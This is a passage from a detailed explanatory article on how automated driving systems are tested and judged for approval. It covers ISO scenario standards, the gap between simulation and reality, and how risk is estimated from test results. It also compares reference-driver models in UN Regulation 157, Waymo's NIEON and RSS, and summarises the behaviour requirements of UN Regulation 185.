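7. Combine the results into an overall evaluation.

A critical scenario contains at least one risk factor, a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. In a hazardous scenario, harm occurs unless someone or something other than the ADS prevents it. Case B is therefore critical for any car, but hazardous only for one that cannot brake in time.

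ISO 34502 groups critical scenarios by the part of the driving task they disturb. In traffic-related scenarios, other road users create the difficulty, as in the cut-in. In perception-related scenarios, something impairs the car's view, such as low sun behind the other car or a truck hiding that car. In vehicle-control scenarios, something disturbs the car's motion, such as a crosswind or a slippery bend. The groups roughly match the separate tests of planning, sensing and actuation in ISO 21448.

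Grouping scenarios makes the search manageable, but some dangers arise only when scenarios from two groups coincide. In Case B, the car must brake at 6.9 m/s² to avoid a collision when another vehicle cuts in. If the road is wet and its surface allows only 5 m/s², the car will collide, although it might pass both a cut-in test on a dry road and a braking test on a wet one.

In ISO 34502, the search for scenarios starts from the road, largely without regard to how a particular car works. ISO says this lets developers and regulators reuse the analysis for different systems with the same scenario space. However, the analysis leaves out weaknesses of a particular design, such as the errors of a machine-learning classifier. ISO assigns those to the system-based analysis in ISO 21448 and requires developers to apply the two standards together. ISO 34502 also covers only limited-access highways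 and excludes misuse, so a team that evaluates a city taxi at a pedestrian crossing has to develop its own extension of the method.

ISO 34505, published in June 2025, adds criteria for deciding which scenarios to test first. One is criticality, which a team can estimate before the test from the expected time to collision and speed of impact. Another is complexity, which grows with the number of factors that could influence the car. The third is exposure, the probability that the scenario occurs. ISO notes that a fully concrete scenario has a mathematical probability of zero because its parameters are continuous. Developers can therefore estimate exposure only for a range, such as gaps between 15 and 25 metres, and not for a gap of exactly 20 metres.

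Once the tests are complete, ISO 34505 requires teams to check the validity of the simulation, the real-world exposure of the executed tests and their traceability to requirements. Its subclause on coverage contains only recommendations. ISO 34503 requires developers to compare the set of test scenarios with the ODD, but this does not oblige them to reach a given degree of coverage.

ISO/TS 5083 places testing within a safety case for a particular feature in a particular environment. Under Clause 6, developers define the feature, the tolerable risk and the safety requirements. Clause 7 covers the design, its verification and confirmation of the things outside the ADS that safety depends on, such as user training. Clause 8 includes computing collision rates as an example solution for validation. Clause 9 extends the safety case to monitoring, maintenance and changes after launch, and Clause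 10 gives further considerations on verification and validation. The same simulated cut-in can serve as evidence for verification if its pass mark comes from the specification, or for validation if the team uses it to estimate a collision rate. ISO has listed the document for revision since December 2025, seven months after publishing it.

### Simulation, test track and public road

| Where the test takes place | What it can show | What it leaves open |
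|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software responds to thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors, tyres and people behave like the models |
| Test track | How the real car senses, steers and brakes in a planned encounter | How it copes with crowded surroundings and weather that the team cannot reproduce |
| Public road | How the car performs in ordinary traffic, including situations nobody has listed | How it handles rare dangers, unless the fleet drives enormous distances |

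Many tests combine real and simulated components. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, for example, a real car drives on an empty track while its software responds to a virtual environment. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, warns that labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" do not specify which components are real. If the planner receives perfect positions for every object, even a test with a real car does not measure the effect of perception errors.

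The survey distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not happen on the road, and it wastes engineers' time. False confidence, when the car passes in simulation but would fail in reality, is more serious because it can put a dangerous car into traffic.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco measured both errors with a small model car on indoor tracks. They built a virtual copy of the car and the room, and tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that converted camera images directly into driving commands. The other used a laser-based depth sensor to locate obstacles and a separate planner to steer round them. In a mixed-reality version of the test, the real car received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number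 of runs in which the car left the road or hit an obstacle.

| System and track | Real runs | Pure simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator was therefore too lenient in two cases and too harsh in one, so no fixed safety margin would have corrected it. The researchers then gave the depth-sensor system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system passed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, which shows that the original failures came from perception. The simulator also had errors in vehicle motion. In left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's radius of 1.79 metres.

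The samples are small. If the four failures in the first row were scattered at random over its sixteen runs, all four would fall on the same side about one time in thirteen. The experiment with true positions makes chance a less likely explanation, and the camera result in the second row is much clearer. But these results come from a model car in a laboratory, so they can't be used to estimate how often simulators for full-size cars are wrong.

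### How engineers establish a simulator's credibility

According to the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the situations compared. For the cut-in, a team might run the car on a track with gaps of 15, 20 and 30 metres, repeat the runs in simulation, and check whether the smallest distance between the cars agrees to within a tolerance set in advance. If it does, the team has good reason to trust the simulator for a gap of 25 metres on a similar surface, but would need further justification to use it for a gap of 8 metres or for rain.

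The tolerance for simulator error should suit the verdict the simulation supports. In case B, reacting after 1.2 seconds instead of 1 second raises the necessary braking from 6.9 to 9.3 m/s², which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. A simulator error of 0.2 seconds could therefore turn a fail into a pass in case B, but would make no difference in case A. The survey recommends running matched real and simulated tests, especially near the pass mark, and reporting how often the verdicts disagree in each direction. Little existing research traces simulator errors through to the verdict. Only 61 of the 235 studies use measures from more than one of four families (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes), and even these do not necessarily show that a sensing error changed a verdict.

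Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety ratings, also combines checks on the models with physical tests. Its procedure allows simulations to assume idealised perception, so a good virtual result does not establish that the car would have detected the hazard. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) argues that validation should extend beyond the simulator to the scenario database, the software that selects tests from it, and the dummy targets and measuring equipment on the track.

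A regulator may struggle to check any of this. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to assessing credibility and finds that they rely largely on self-reported information, which is a particular weakness when the models come from outside suppliers. All five also assess models individually, but a simulator combines many. A sound radar model connected to a sound tyre model can still give wrong results if, for example, data passes between them too late.

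### What a high pass rate implies about risk

Even in a perfect simulator, the proportion of tests a system fails depends on how many difficult cases the testers included, so it does not show how often the system would fail in traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that Autoware, another open-source driving system, passed 32 of 46 simulated cut-ins and all 84 tests in which another vehicle encroached on its lane. The 14 failed cut-ins reveal a serious weakness, but they do not mean that Autoware would fail in 30% of the cut-ins it meets on a motorway.

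The expected harm per hour of driving is

R = Σ λᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ + R₀.

For each type of scenario i in the catalogue, λᵢ is the number of encounters per hour, pᵢ is the probability that the car crashes in an encounter, and sᵢ is the average harm of such a crash. R₀ is the harm from everything the catalogue omits. The tests mainly supply information about pᵢ.

Two cars with the same pass rate on a catalogue of scenarios can fail at very different rates on the road, because some scenarios occur more often than others. Suppose each car fails ten scenarios out of 1,000, so both score 99%. If the first car meets each of its ten once in 1,000 hours, it will fail about once every 100 hours. If the second meets each of its ten once in ten million hours, it will fail once in a million hours, so the first car fails 10,000 times as often.

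Op den Camp and de Gelder, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, answer this objection by estimating λᵢ from vehicles that record everyday traffic. They combine it with crash probabilities and injuries from simulation and sum the results over the whole ODD. The tests can still concentrate on difficult cases if the evaluators apply importance weights, which multiply each result by how common its conditions are on the road divided by how common they were in the test.

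Suppose 1% of cut-ins leave a gap of less than 10 metres. A team simulates 500 of these close cut-ins and 500 wider ones, and the car fails 50 of the close ones and none of the wider ones. The raw failure rate is 5%. But close cut-ins are half of the tests and only 1% of cut-ins on the road, so each close test gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. A car that meets two cut-ins an hour would therefore fail about once every 500 hours.

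Most of the uncertainty now comes from the easy cases, the wider cut-ins, which make up 99% of all cut-ins. At 95% confidence, 500 of these without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%, so the real total could be several times the estimate. Op den Camp and de Gelder advise testing common scenarios as well as challenging ones, and this uncertainty is a good reason to do so. More simulated runs would narrow the range only if the simulator is accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that tests sharing a modelling error are not independent evidence, so even a million passes with the same faulty tyre model cannot make up for the fault.

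The omitted scenarios are harder to deal with. Suppose 200 rare types of scenario each occur once in 10,000 hours of driving, and a team builds its catalogue from 20,000 hours of recordings. The probability of missing any particular type is e^(−2), or about 13.5%, so the team should expect to miss 27. One of those 27 types will occur about once every 370 hours. The car may well handle most of them, but the catalogue has no tests to check this.

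Simulators can limit which scenarios are tested. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a simulator common in research, contain only two roundabouts, so randomly chosen routes are unlikely to test roundabouts adequately. A checklist based on the ODD would also be incomplete because, as ISO acknowledges, no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the area where the car operates.

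One remedy is to pool data. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe two European projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, which connect separate scenario databases so that a user can search them together. SYNERGIES is also developing measures of how completely the selected scenarios cover an ODD. In the example above, five times as many recordings would reduce the expected number of missing types from 27 to almost zero. However, real traffic also contains much rarer types. Betschinske and colleagues also warn that even unlimited data may not give full coverage if the collection method is inadequate. For example, vehicles that record only by day will never capture an unlit cyclist at night.

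Researchers can also calculate the probability that a scenario type of a given frequency has not yet appeared in a dataset, using a method cited by Betschinske and colleagues. ISO 34502 has an annex on constrained random testing, which searches for unknown critical scenarios by generating combinations that nobody chose by hand. Driving on public roads then helps check both methods.

Defenders of catalogues can also reply that many uses do not require a risk estimate. An engineer who finds that the car fails case B can repair the fault without knowing how common case B is, and can rerun the catalogue after every software update to check whether the fault has returned. A developer who does want to estimate risk has to state how complete the catalogue needs to be, and Betschinske and colleagues found no specific threshold for this in the literature.

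## What standard of driving must the car meet?

A car that hits the other vehicle in case A of the cut-in has plainly driven badly, but in case C it may have driven as well as anyone could. To judge the tests in between, evaluators need a standard for how well the car must drive. The UN rules compare the car with a competent and careful human driver.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h, requires that an activated system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful driver would avoid it in simulation. An annex defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Op den Camp and de Gelder note that the European Union's approval rules make the same comparison. UN News reported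 that the new UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

Competence suggests skill, and care suggests attention and restraint, so a quick-witted driver who follows too closely is competent but not careful. The phrase contains no numbers, so someone still has to decide how fast a competent and careful driver reacts, how hard they brake and how early they notice a hazard.

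In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed explanatory text on the required standard of driving for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the World Forum. Under this text, manufacturers can compare the car with a reference driver, usually a formula for how a competent human would react, or assess the car's behaviour directly against a description of good driving. Either way, they have to explain how they arrived at the reference driver or description and how it allows for national differences. A fuller wording for the same document adds that no approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may combine several. The guidance is still a draft, but the World Forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

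### The cut-in rule in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 contains the most precise version of the reference-driver approach. The current text, the 01 series of amendments, took effect in January 2023. The supplements adopted up to June 2025, listed in the World Forum's (WP.29) *UN R157* (2022), deal with other matters, such as data flags and restarting the system.

Paragraph 5.2.5.2 requires the car to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed if

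TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

TTC is the time to collision and v_rel is the difference in speed. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². Multiplying both sides by v_rel shows that the gap must exceed the distance lost during the delay plus the distance needed to brake to the other vehicle's speed.

The car has more than a second in all to respond, although a delay of 0.35 seconds alone would be very short for a human. The delay is measured from when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, and the rule applies only if that vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before then.

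In case B, the other car is 40 km/h slower, so v_rel is 11.1 m/s and the threshold is 11.1/12 + 0.35 = 1.28 seconds. When the other car reaches the line, it is 20 metres ahead and the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, its tyre takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the point where the time to collision is measured under the rule. That leaves 1.5 seconds, which is above the threshold, so the automated car must avoid the collision. In case C, the gap is 8 metres and only 0.4 seconds remain at that point, so this paragraph does not require the automated car to avoid the collision. The general duty to avoid any collision it can safely avoid still applies.

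### A driver who reacts and brakes

Annex 3 of the regulation offers two models of the competent and careful driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. "Performance model 1", which came from a Japanese proposal, works in steps:

1. A vehicle may wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane without causing concern.
2. Once it goes further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
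3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², provided that the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

Suppose in case B the other car starts in the middle of its lane, with a metre between its side and the line. It leaves the wandering zone 0.625 seconds before it reaches the line. The driver's two delays add up to 1.15 seconds, so braking begins 0.525 seconds after the other car reaches the line, by which time the gap has shrunk from 20 to 14.2 metres. While the braking force builds up, the car closes another 6.2 metres and v_rel falls to 8.8 m/s. Reducing v_rel to zero takes another 8.8²/(2 × 7.6), or about 5.1 metres. The driver needs 11.3 metres in total and has 14.2, so the collision is preventable.

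In case D, the other car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s and leaves a gap of 18 metres. The time to collision at the measuring point is 1.4 seconds, so paragraph 5.2.5.2 still requires the automated car to avoid the collision. The modelled driver takes as long to react as before, but the other car arrives sooner. Braking begins with only 9.9 metres left, and the cars collide at a relative speed of about 17 km/h. Under model 1, this collision is unpreventable. A manufacturer could not rely on the model here, because the annex is guidance and the paragraph is a requirement, but the two tests come from the same regulation and are meant to describe the same level of driving.

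### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had doubts about the Japanese model from the start. In a 2020 presentation published by SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, the JRC praised the model as transparent and simple but objected that nobody had properly validated it. The JRC also said that the attentive driver it assumed was unrepresentative, and that it left out what modern safety technology could add.

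The JRC's alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, became "performance model 2" in the regulation. It represents a driver who slows down before an emergency develops. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

The modelled driver first checks whether the other vehicle is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the car, and whether it would enter the car's path before the car passes it. If so, the model calculates two values.

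The proactive value, PFS, depends on whether the driver could still stop if the other vehicle braked hard, at 7 m/s². It is 0 if comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, 1 if even 6 m/s² would not, and in between otherwise. The critical value, CFS, assumes that the other vehicle keeps its present speed. It compares the gap with two distances which, for a car that is not already braking, are

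d_safe = v_rel × τ + v_rel² / (2 × 4)

d_unsafe = v_rel × τ + v_rel² / (2 × 6),

where τ is the reaction time of 0.75 seconds. CFS is 0 when the gap is longer than d_safe, 1 when it is shorter than d_unsafe, and changes evenly between them. The braking in m/s² is then

- 4 × PFS, if CFS is 0
- 4 + 2 × CFS, if CFS is above 0.

In case B, the gap is 31 metres when the other car starts to move sideways. A driver would need more than 100 metres to stop comfortably behind a hard-braking car, so PFS is 1. The gap exceeds both critical distances, 23.8 and 18.6 metres, so CFS is still 0. The model therefore sets the deceleration at 4 m/s². After the reaction time, braking begins a quarter of a second before the other car reaches the line, and more than three-quarters of a second before the driver in model 1 would brake. Braking early also prevents a collision in case D.

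| Cut-in | Paragraph 5.2.5.2 | Performance model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 m gap, 20 km/h slower | Must avoid | Preventable | Preventable |
| B: 20 m gap, 40 km/h slower | Must avoid | Preventable | Preventable |
| C: 8 m gap, 40 km/h slower | No duty under this paragraph | Unpreventable | Unpreventable |
| D: as B, but 18 m gap and faster sideways movement | Must avoid | Unpreventable | Preventable |

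### Which model drives like a careful person?

The JRC's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compares four models: the regulation's two original tests, the Fuzzy Safety Model, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an industry model that expresses safe distances as formulas. The JRC applied them to the regulation's three motorway situations, in which a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a slower one ahead, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It then checked the models' classifications against recordings of real traffic.

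The other three models either do nothing or brake fully. The JRC objected that this leaves out defensive driving, since a careful person slows gently to avoid an emergency. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations that counted as unpreventable, and the Fuzzy Safety Model classified the real traffic best. However, the JRC had designed that model itself, and the traffic data came from drone recordings of everyday driving on German motorways. Such data can reveal a model that crashes where ordinary drivers had no trouble, but they contain few situations near the limit of what a driver can do.

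*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) examined that limit. The researchers took 38 cut-ins from a large American study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. In each, the driver had braked suddenly and narrowly avoided a crash. The researchers reconstructed the two cars' movements, removed the driver's braking, and simulated how each of the regulation's two driver models would respond instead.

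| | Human drivers | Performance model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a braking response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Typical (median) start of braking | | 0.5 s later than the human | 0.7 s earlier than the human |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and model 1 still crashed in three of those 24. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, as in case D. Olleja and colleagues explain that the model tracks only the other car's position and then waits a fixed time, however urgent the situation. They conclude that it can't count as a competent and careful driver.

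The perfect human record is less significant than it seems, because the study selected near-crashes and left out crashes. But the larger set of 685 events included only three crashes, too few for their omission to distort the comparison much. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that the group drove no better than average. If so, a careful driver should have braked earlier than the volunteers did, but model 1 braked later.

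The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite weakness and sometimes brakes too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and once it reacted to a vehicle that was still two lanes away. If a vehicle drifts slightly within its lane and swerves across two seconds later, the model avoids the crash because it slowed at the first drift. A careful human would have ignored that drift. The crash would then count as preventable, and an automated car would fail the test for a crash that a careful human might not have avoided. Some regulators may want a standard that strict, but they could not accurately call it the standard of a human driver.

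In *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes* (2025), Solin (a master's student at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden) instead reconstructed real cut-in collisions from Volvo's accident database and replaced the driver who had kept to the lane with different driver models. Among frontal collisions, one of the regulation's two models avoided 38.5% and the other 81.8%. An idealised model that reacted sooner and braked harder than any real car avoided them all. A manufacturer's choice of model could decide whether nearly half of these crashes count against its car. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the thesis gives the Fuzzy Safety Model's maximum braking as 0.6 m/s² where the regulation gives 6 m/s², though this may be only a misprint.

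One defence of model 1 is that paragraph 5.1.1.2 of the regulation separately requires the system to "demonstrate anticipatory behaviour", for example towards pedestrians and vehicles cutting in. In principle, that makes up for the model's lack of anticipation, but the paragraph has no formula, so the authority has to judge how much anticipation is enough.

Both driver models in the regulation can only brake. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) found that letting a reference driver swerve into another lane makes the benchmark more demanding, especially when the car is closing fast on a vehicle ahead. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) staged cut-ins with real vehicles and reported that the Fuzzy Safety Model can also grade preventable cases by difficulty. A test team could use these grades to pick a few cut-ins that range from easy to nearly impossible.

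### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, built its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). It represents a sober person who is looking at the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the company uses NIEON as a pass mark in simulated and staged conflicts.

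NIEON has no fixed reaction time. Waymo's researchers fitted response times to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road, and found a roughly straight-line relation:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

The ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. A car that swerves across abruptly has a short ramp-up time and gets a faster response than one that drifts over slowly. The ramp-up time therefore accounts for urgency, which model 1 leaves out.

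Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the intercept, which has much the same effect as choosing a quicker percentile of the human population. It applies a stricter test to conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users by using a lower intercept than it does for conflicts with vehicles.

In a separate 2022 study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated both NIEON and the company's driving system in the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions and the Waymo system prevented 75%. Waymo built the car's software, chose the benchmark and ran the simulations, so the result is best read as the company's own evidence that it met its own standard. The comparison is still demanding because NIEON is never tired, drunk or looking elsewhere, as many people involved in real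 crashes are.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed RSS in 2017, starting from the question of who is to blame for a collision. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) presents the model as five rules: the car must keep a safe distance from the car in front, not cut in recklessly, take right of way only when others give it, be cautious where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so safely.

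The first rule has an exact form. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) lists its inputs as the two speeds, the response time, and the greatest acceleration and braking to expect. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

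Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

That is a gap of 3.4 seconds, and in dense traffic other cars would constantly move into it. If the rear car must instead brake at 6 m/s² or more, the distance falls to 60 metres, which is the familiar two-second gap.

*Vision Zero* (2019) claims a mathematical guarantee that no collision occurs if everyone complies with RSS. The guarantee also depends on the model's parameter values, and it fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max or hits a wall and stops at once. Because real drivers do not all comply, the practical use of RSS is to decide whether a car behaved properly when someone else did not.

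This differs from asking whether a collision was preventable. Suppose that in case B the situation becomes dangerous under RSS as the other car reaches the line. A car that responds after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 26.5 metres but has only 20, so it crashes. The other driver created the danger by cutting in recklessly, and the automated car responded as its parameters require. The automated car would still fail Regulation 157, because a competent and careful driver could have braked harder and avoided the crash. The fifth RSS rule reduces this difference by an amount that depends on which manoeuvres the developer counts as available.

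### IEEE 2846 and assumptions about others

All these formulas contain guesses about what other people will do. The Fuzzy Safety Model assumes that a vehicle ahead brakes at 7 m/s² at most, and the cut-in condition in paragraph 5.2.5.2 assumes that it does not brake at all. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the minimum assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account in a set of common driving situations. These include assumptions about how fast another road user may be going, how hard they may brake or accelerate, how quickly they may move sideways and how long they take to respond.

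Developers have to assume limits, for instance, on how hard the car ahead might brake and how fast a nearby pedestrian might walk or run. The standard does not set the values of these limits, and it applies to any model, including RSS.

A small change in the assumption about how hard the car in front might brake can change whether the same driving counts as safe. Suppose an automated car follows another at 90 metres, with both at 30 m/s as before. If the front car is assumed to brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe distance is 103 metres and the automated car is too close. Lowering the assumed maximum to 6 m/s² reduces the safe distance to 84 metres, so the automated car is far enough back.

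The right parameter values depend partly on local custom. The 2020 paper on RSS argues that the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" and that developers should tune them to local expectations. A critic could object that this lets a developer tune the parameters until the car passes. IEEE 2846 can't prevent that, but once a braking assumption is written down, a reviewer can compare it with measurements of how hard people in that place brake.

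### Assessing the driving directly

Reference drivers are suited to judging short emergencies with a clear start. They are less useful for a whole journey, where a car may follow too closely for an hour without any conflict. The behaviour-based approach also covers ordinary driving.

Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method that defines competent driving through "assertions", formulas for the relations between road users, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. A driver is competent as long as each relation stays within an acceptable range. To find the ranges, researchers put expert assessors in cars with human drivers and record the assessors' opinions of the driving. The standard therefore comes from people whose job is to judge driving, and it can include habits that never appear in crash data. The method is laborious, and Op den Camp and de Gelder say it would have to be expanded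 considerably to supply numbers for the many kinds of scenario and the different driving cultures of Europe.

The choice of measure matters as much as the range. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* graded test runs of an automated vehicle on a scale from ultra-conservative to aggressive. Of the 210 runs in one set that ended without a collision, 78% were assertive or aggressive when judged by the smallest distance to the other road user. But 51% of the same runs were ultra-conservative and 28% were aggressive when judged by the time between one road user leaving the shared space and the other entering it. Someone has to decide which measure a careful driver would care about, because it can't be determined from the test runs.

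Direct assessment can, however, reveal faults that a count of collisions would miss. In the six runs that ended in a collision, the vehicle did not brake at all. Braking at between 5.6 and 6.1 m/s² would have avoided the crash, which was within the assessment's assumed maximum of 7.1 m/s². The crashes therefore happened because the vehicle failed to respond, and stronger brakes would not have helped.

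### Average drivers, ideal drivers and totals

A competent and careful driver is better than the average driver, since that average includes people who are drunk or reading messages, but falls short of an ideal driver whose attention never lapses. Developers who use crash statistics or recorded driving as their benchmark therefore can't simply take the mean. The fuller UNECE wording calls for such data to be appropriately selected, processed and interpreted.

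Where the standard falls between an average and an ideal driver can determine whether a collision counts as preventable. In case B, the driver in model 1 stops closing on the other car with 2.8 metres to spare, which is a quarter of a second at the speed they were closing. A driver who took that much longer to react would have crashed, and the collision would have counted as unpreventable. The word "careful" is not precise enough to settle a difference of a quarter of a second. Waymo's adjustable intercept at least makes the choice explicit, and a regulator could do the same by setting a percentile of attentive drivers. So far the UN has preferred to have manufacturers explain their choice.

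A harder disagreement is whether the car must match careful human drivers in total collisions or in each individual case. Suppose that over a certain distance careful human drivers would have ten collisions and an automated car has four, three of which a careful human would have braked in time to avoid. The car is much safer overall, but it fails three times if evaluators judge each case separately. Conversely, a car might avoid every cut-in collision that the reference driver avoids, but linger beside other vehicles where their drivers can't see it. If it meets twice as many cut-ins as a result, it will have about twice as many of the collisions that count as unpreventable. It will still pass every test, because each test begins with the cut-in already under way.

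Those who favour totals argue that a case-by-case rule could block a car that would save lives. Automated cars have different strengths from people, so they will always fail in some situations that a person would find easy. Regulation 157 states that a system may also prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

There are two good reasons not to judge the car only by its total number of crashes. First, doing so is unfair to the person it hits, who gains little from the crashes it prevented elsewhere. Similarly, under ISO 21448, a low average risk does not excuse an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Second, a developer can test before launch how the car responds when another vehicle cuts in, but the crash total becomes known only after an enormous amount of driving.

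Regulation 157 sets a requirement for preventable collisions in its main text and another for the overall level of risk in its annex. It provides formulas only for the first, so a manufacturer can calculate whether its car should have avoided case B but has to argue that the car is safer overall than a careful driver.

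## How do regulators assess driving behaviour for approval?

Regulation 157 can use a formula to test a cut-in because it covers only lane-keeping on motorways. UN Regulation 185 covers all automated driving from Level 3 upwards, in vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks, and no set of formulas could describe good driving for all of them. The World Forum therefore wrote most of Regulation 185's requirements as outcomes. The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its vehicle achieves these outcomes, and an authority decides whether to accept the argument.

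Section 6 of Regulation 185 contains the requirements for the driving system, section 7 those for the manufacturer, and section 8 the provisions for assessment. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) has the same technical basis, but the paragraphs that correspond to sections 6 and 7 have numbers starting with 4 and 5.

### Normal, critical and failure situations

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, listed the draft GTR's main behaviour requirements in comments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency. In normal driving, the vehicle must obey traffic rules within its ODD, respond to relevant objects and events, react properly to priority vehicles such as ambulances, and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. It also needs a strategy for handling instructions from road safety agents, such as police officers directing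 traffic. A system with a person as backup may respond to such instructions by handing control to that person, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online register of papers on vehicle regulation.

A car that joins a motorway, slows for a traffic light or waits to turn across oncoming traffic makes other drivers adjust their speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that in April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance clarifying that such normal interaction does not breach paragraph 6.1.2.3, the rule on disruption. A harder case to assess is a car that accepts only very long gaps and might wait four minutes to turn while ten drivers queue behind it. The draft GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so the manufacturer has to decide how long a wait is unreasonable,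 and the authority has to decide whether it agrees.

Critical situations are those in which a collision threatens. The draft GTR, as quoted by Sidley, requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. In case B of the cut-in, though, the other driver creates the danger, so one could argue that an automated car that failed to brake did not cause the collision. Other requirements cover this case. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, reports that the vehicle must avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

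When the system fails or can no longer continue, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", which normally means a standstill. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a supplier of vehicle security software, explains that the rules distinguish features with a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features without one. If a fallback user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. Under paragraph 6.1.5.4.1, a vehicle of either type that has left its ODD must aim to stop in a safe place while obeying the traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed guidance in April 2026 to correct an earlier draft, which had wrongly suggested that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard.

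The regulation specifies when the vehicle must reach this condition, but not how. Under UNECE's draft guidance on paragraph 7.3.1.14, the vehicle should be at a full stop with its parking brake on, but how it gets there can vary with the situation and the system. Canada has proposed listing three possible stopping positions: in the lane, on the shoulder and in a parking spot. A car stopped in a motorway lane at night is in far more danger than one in a parking spot, so the assessor has to examine why the manufacturer designed the vehicle to stop in one rather than the other.

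### The company, the argument and the tests

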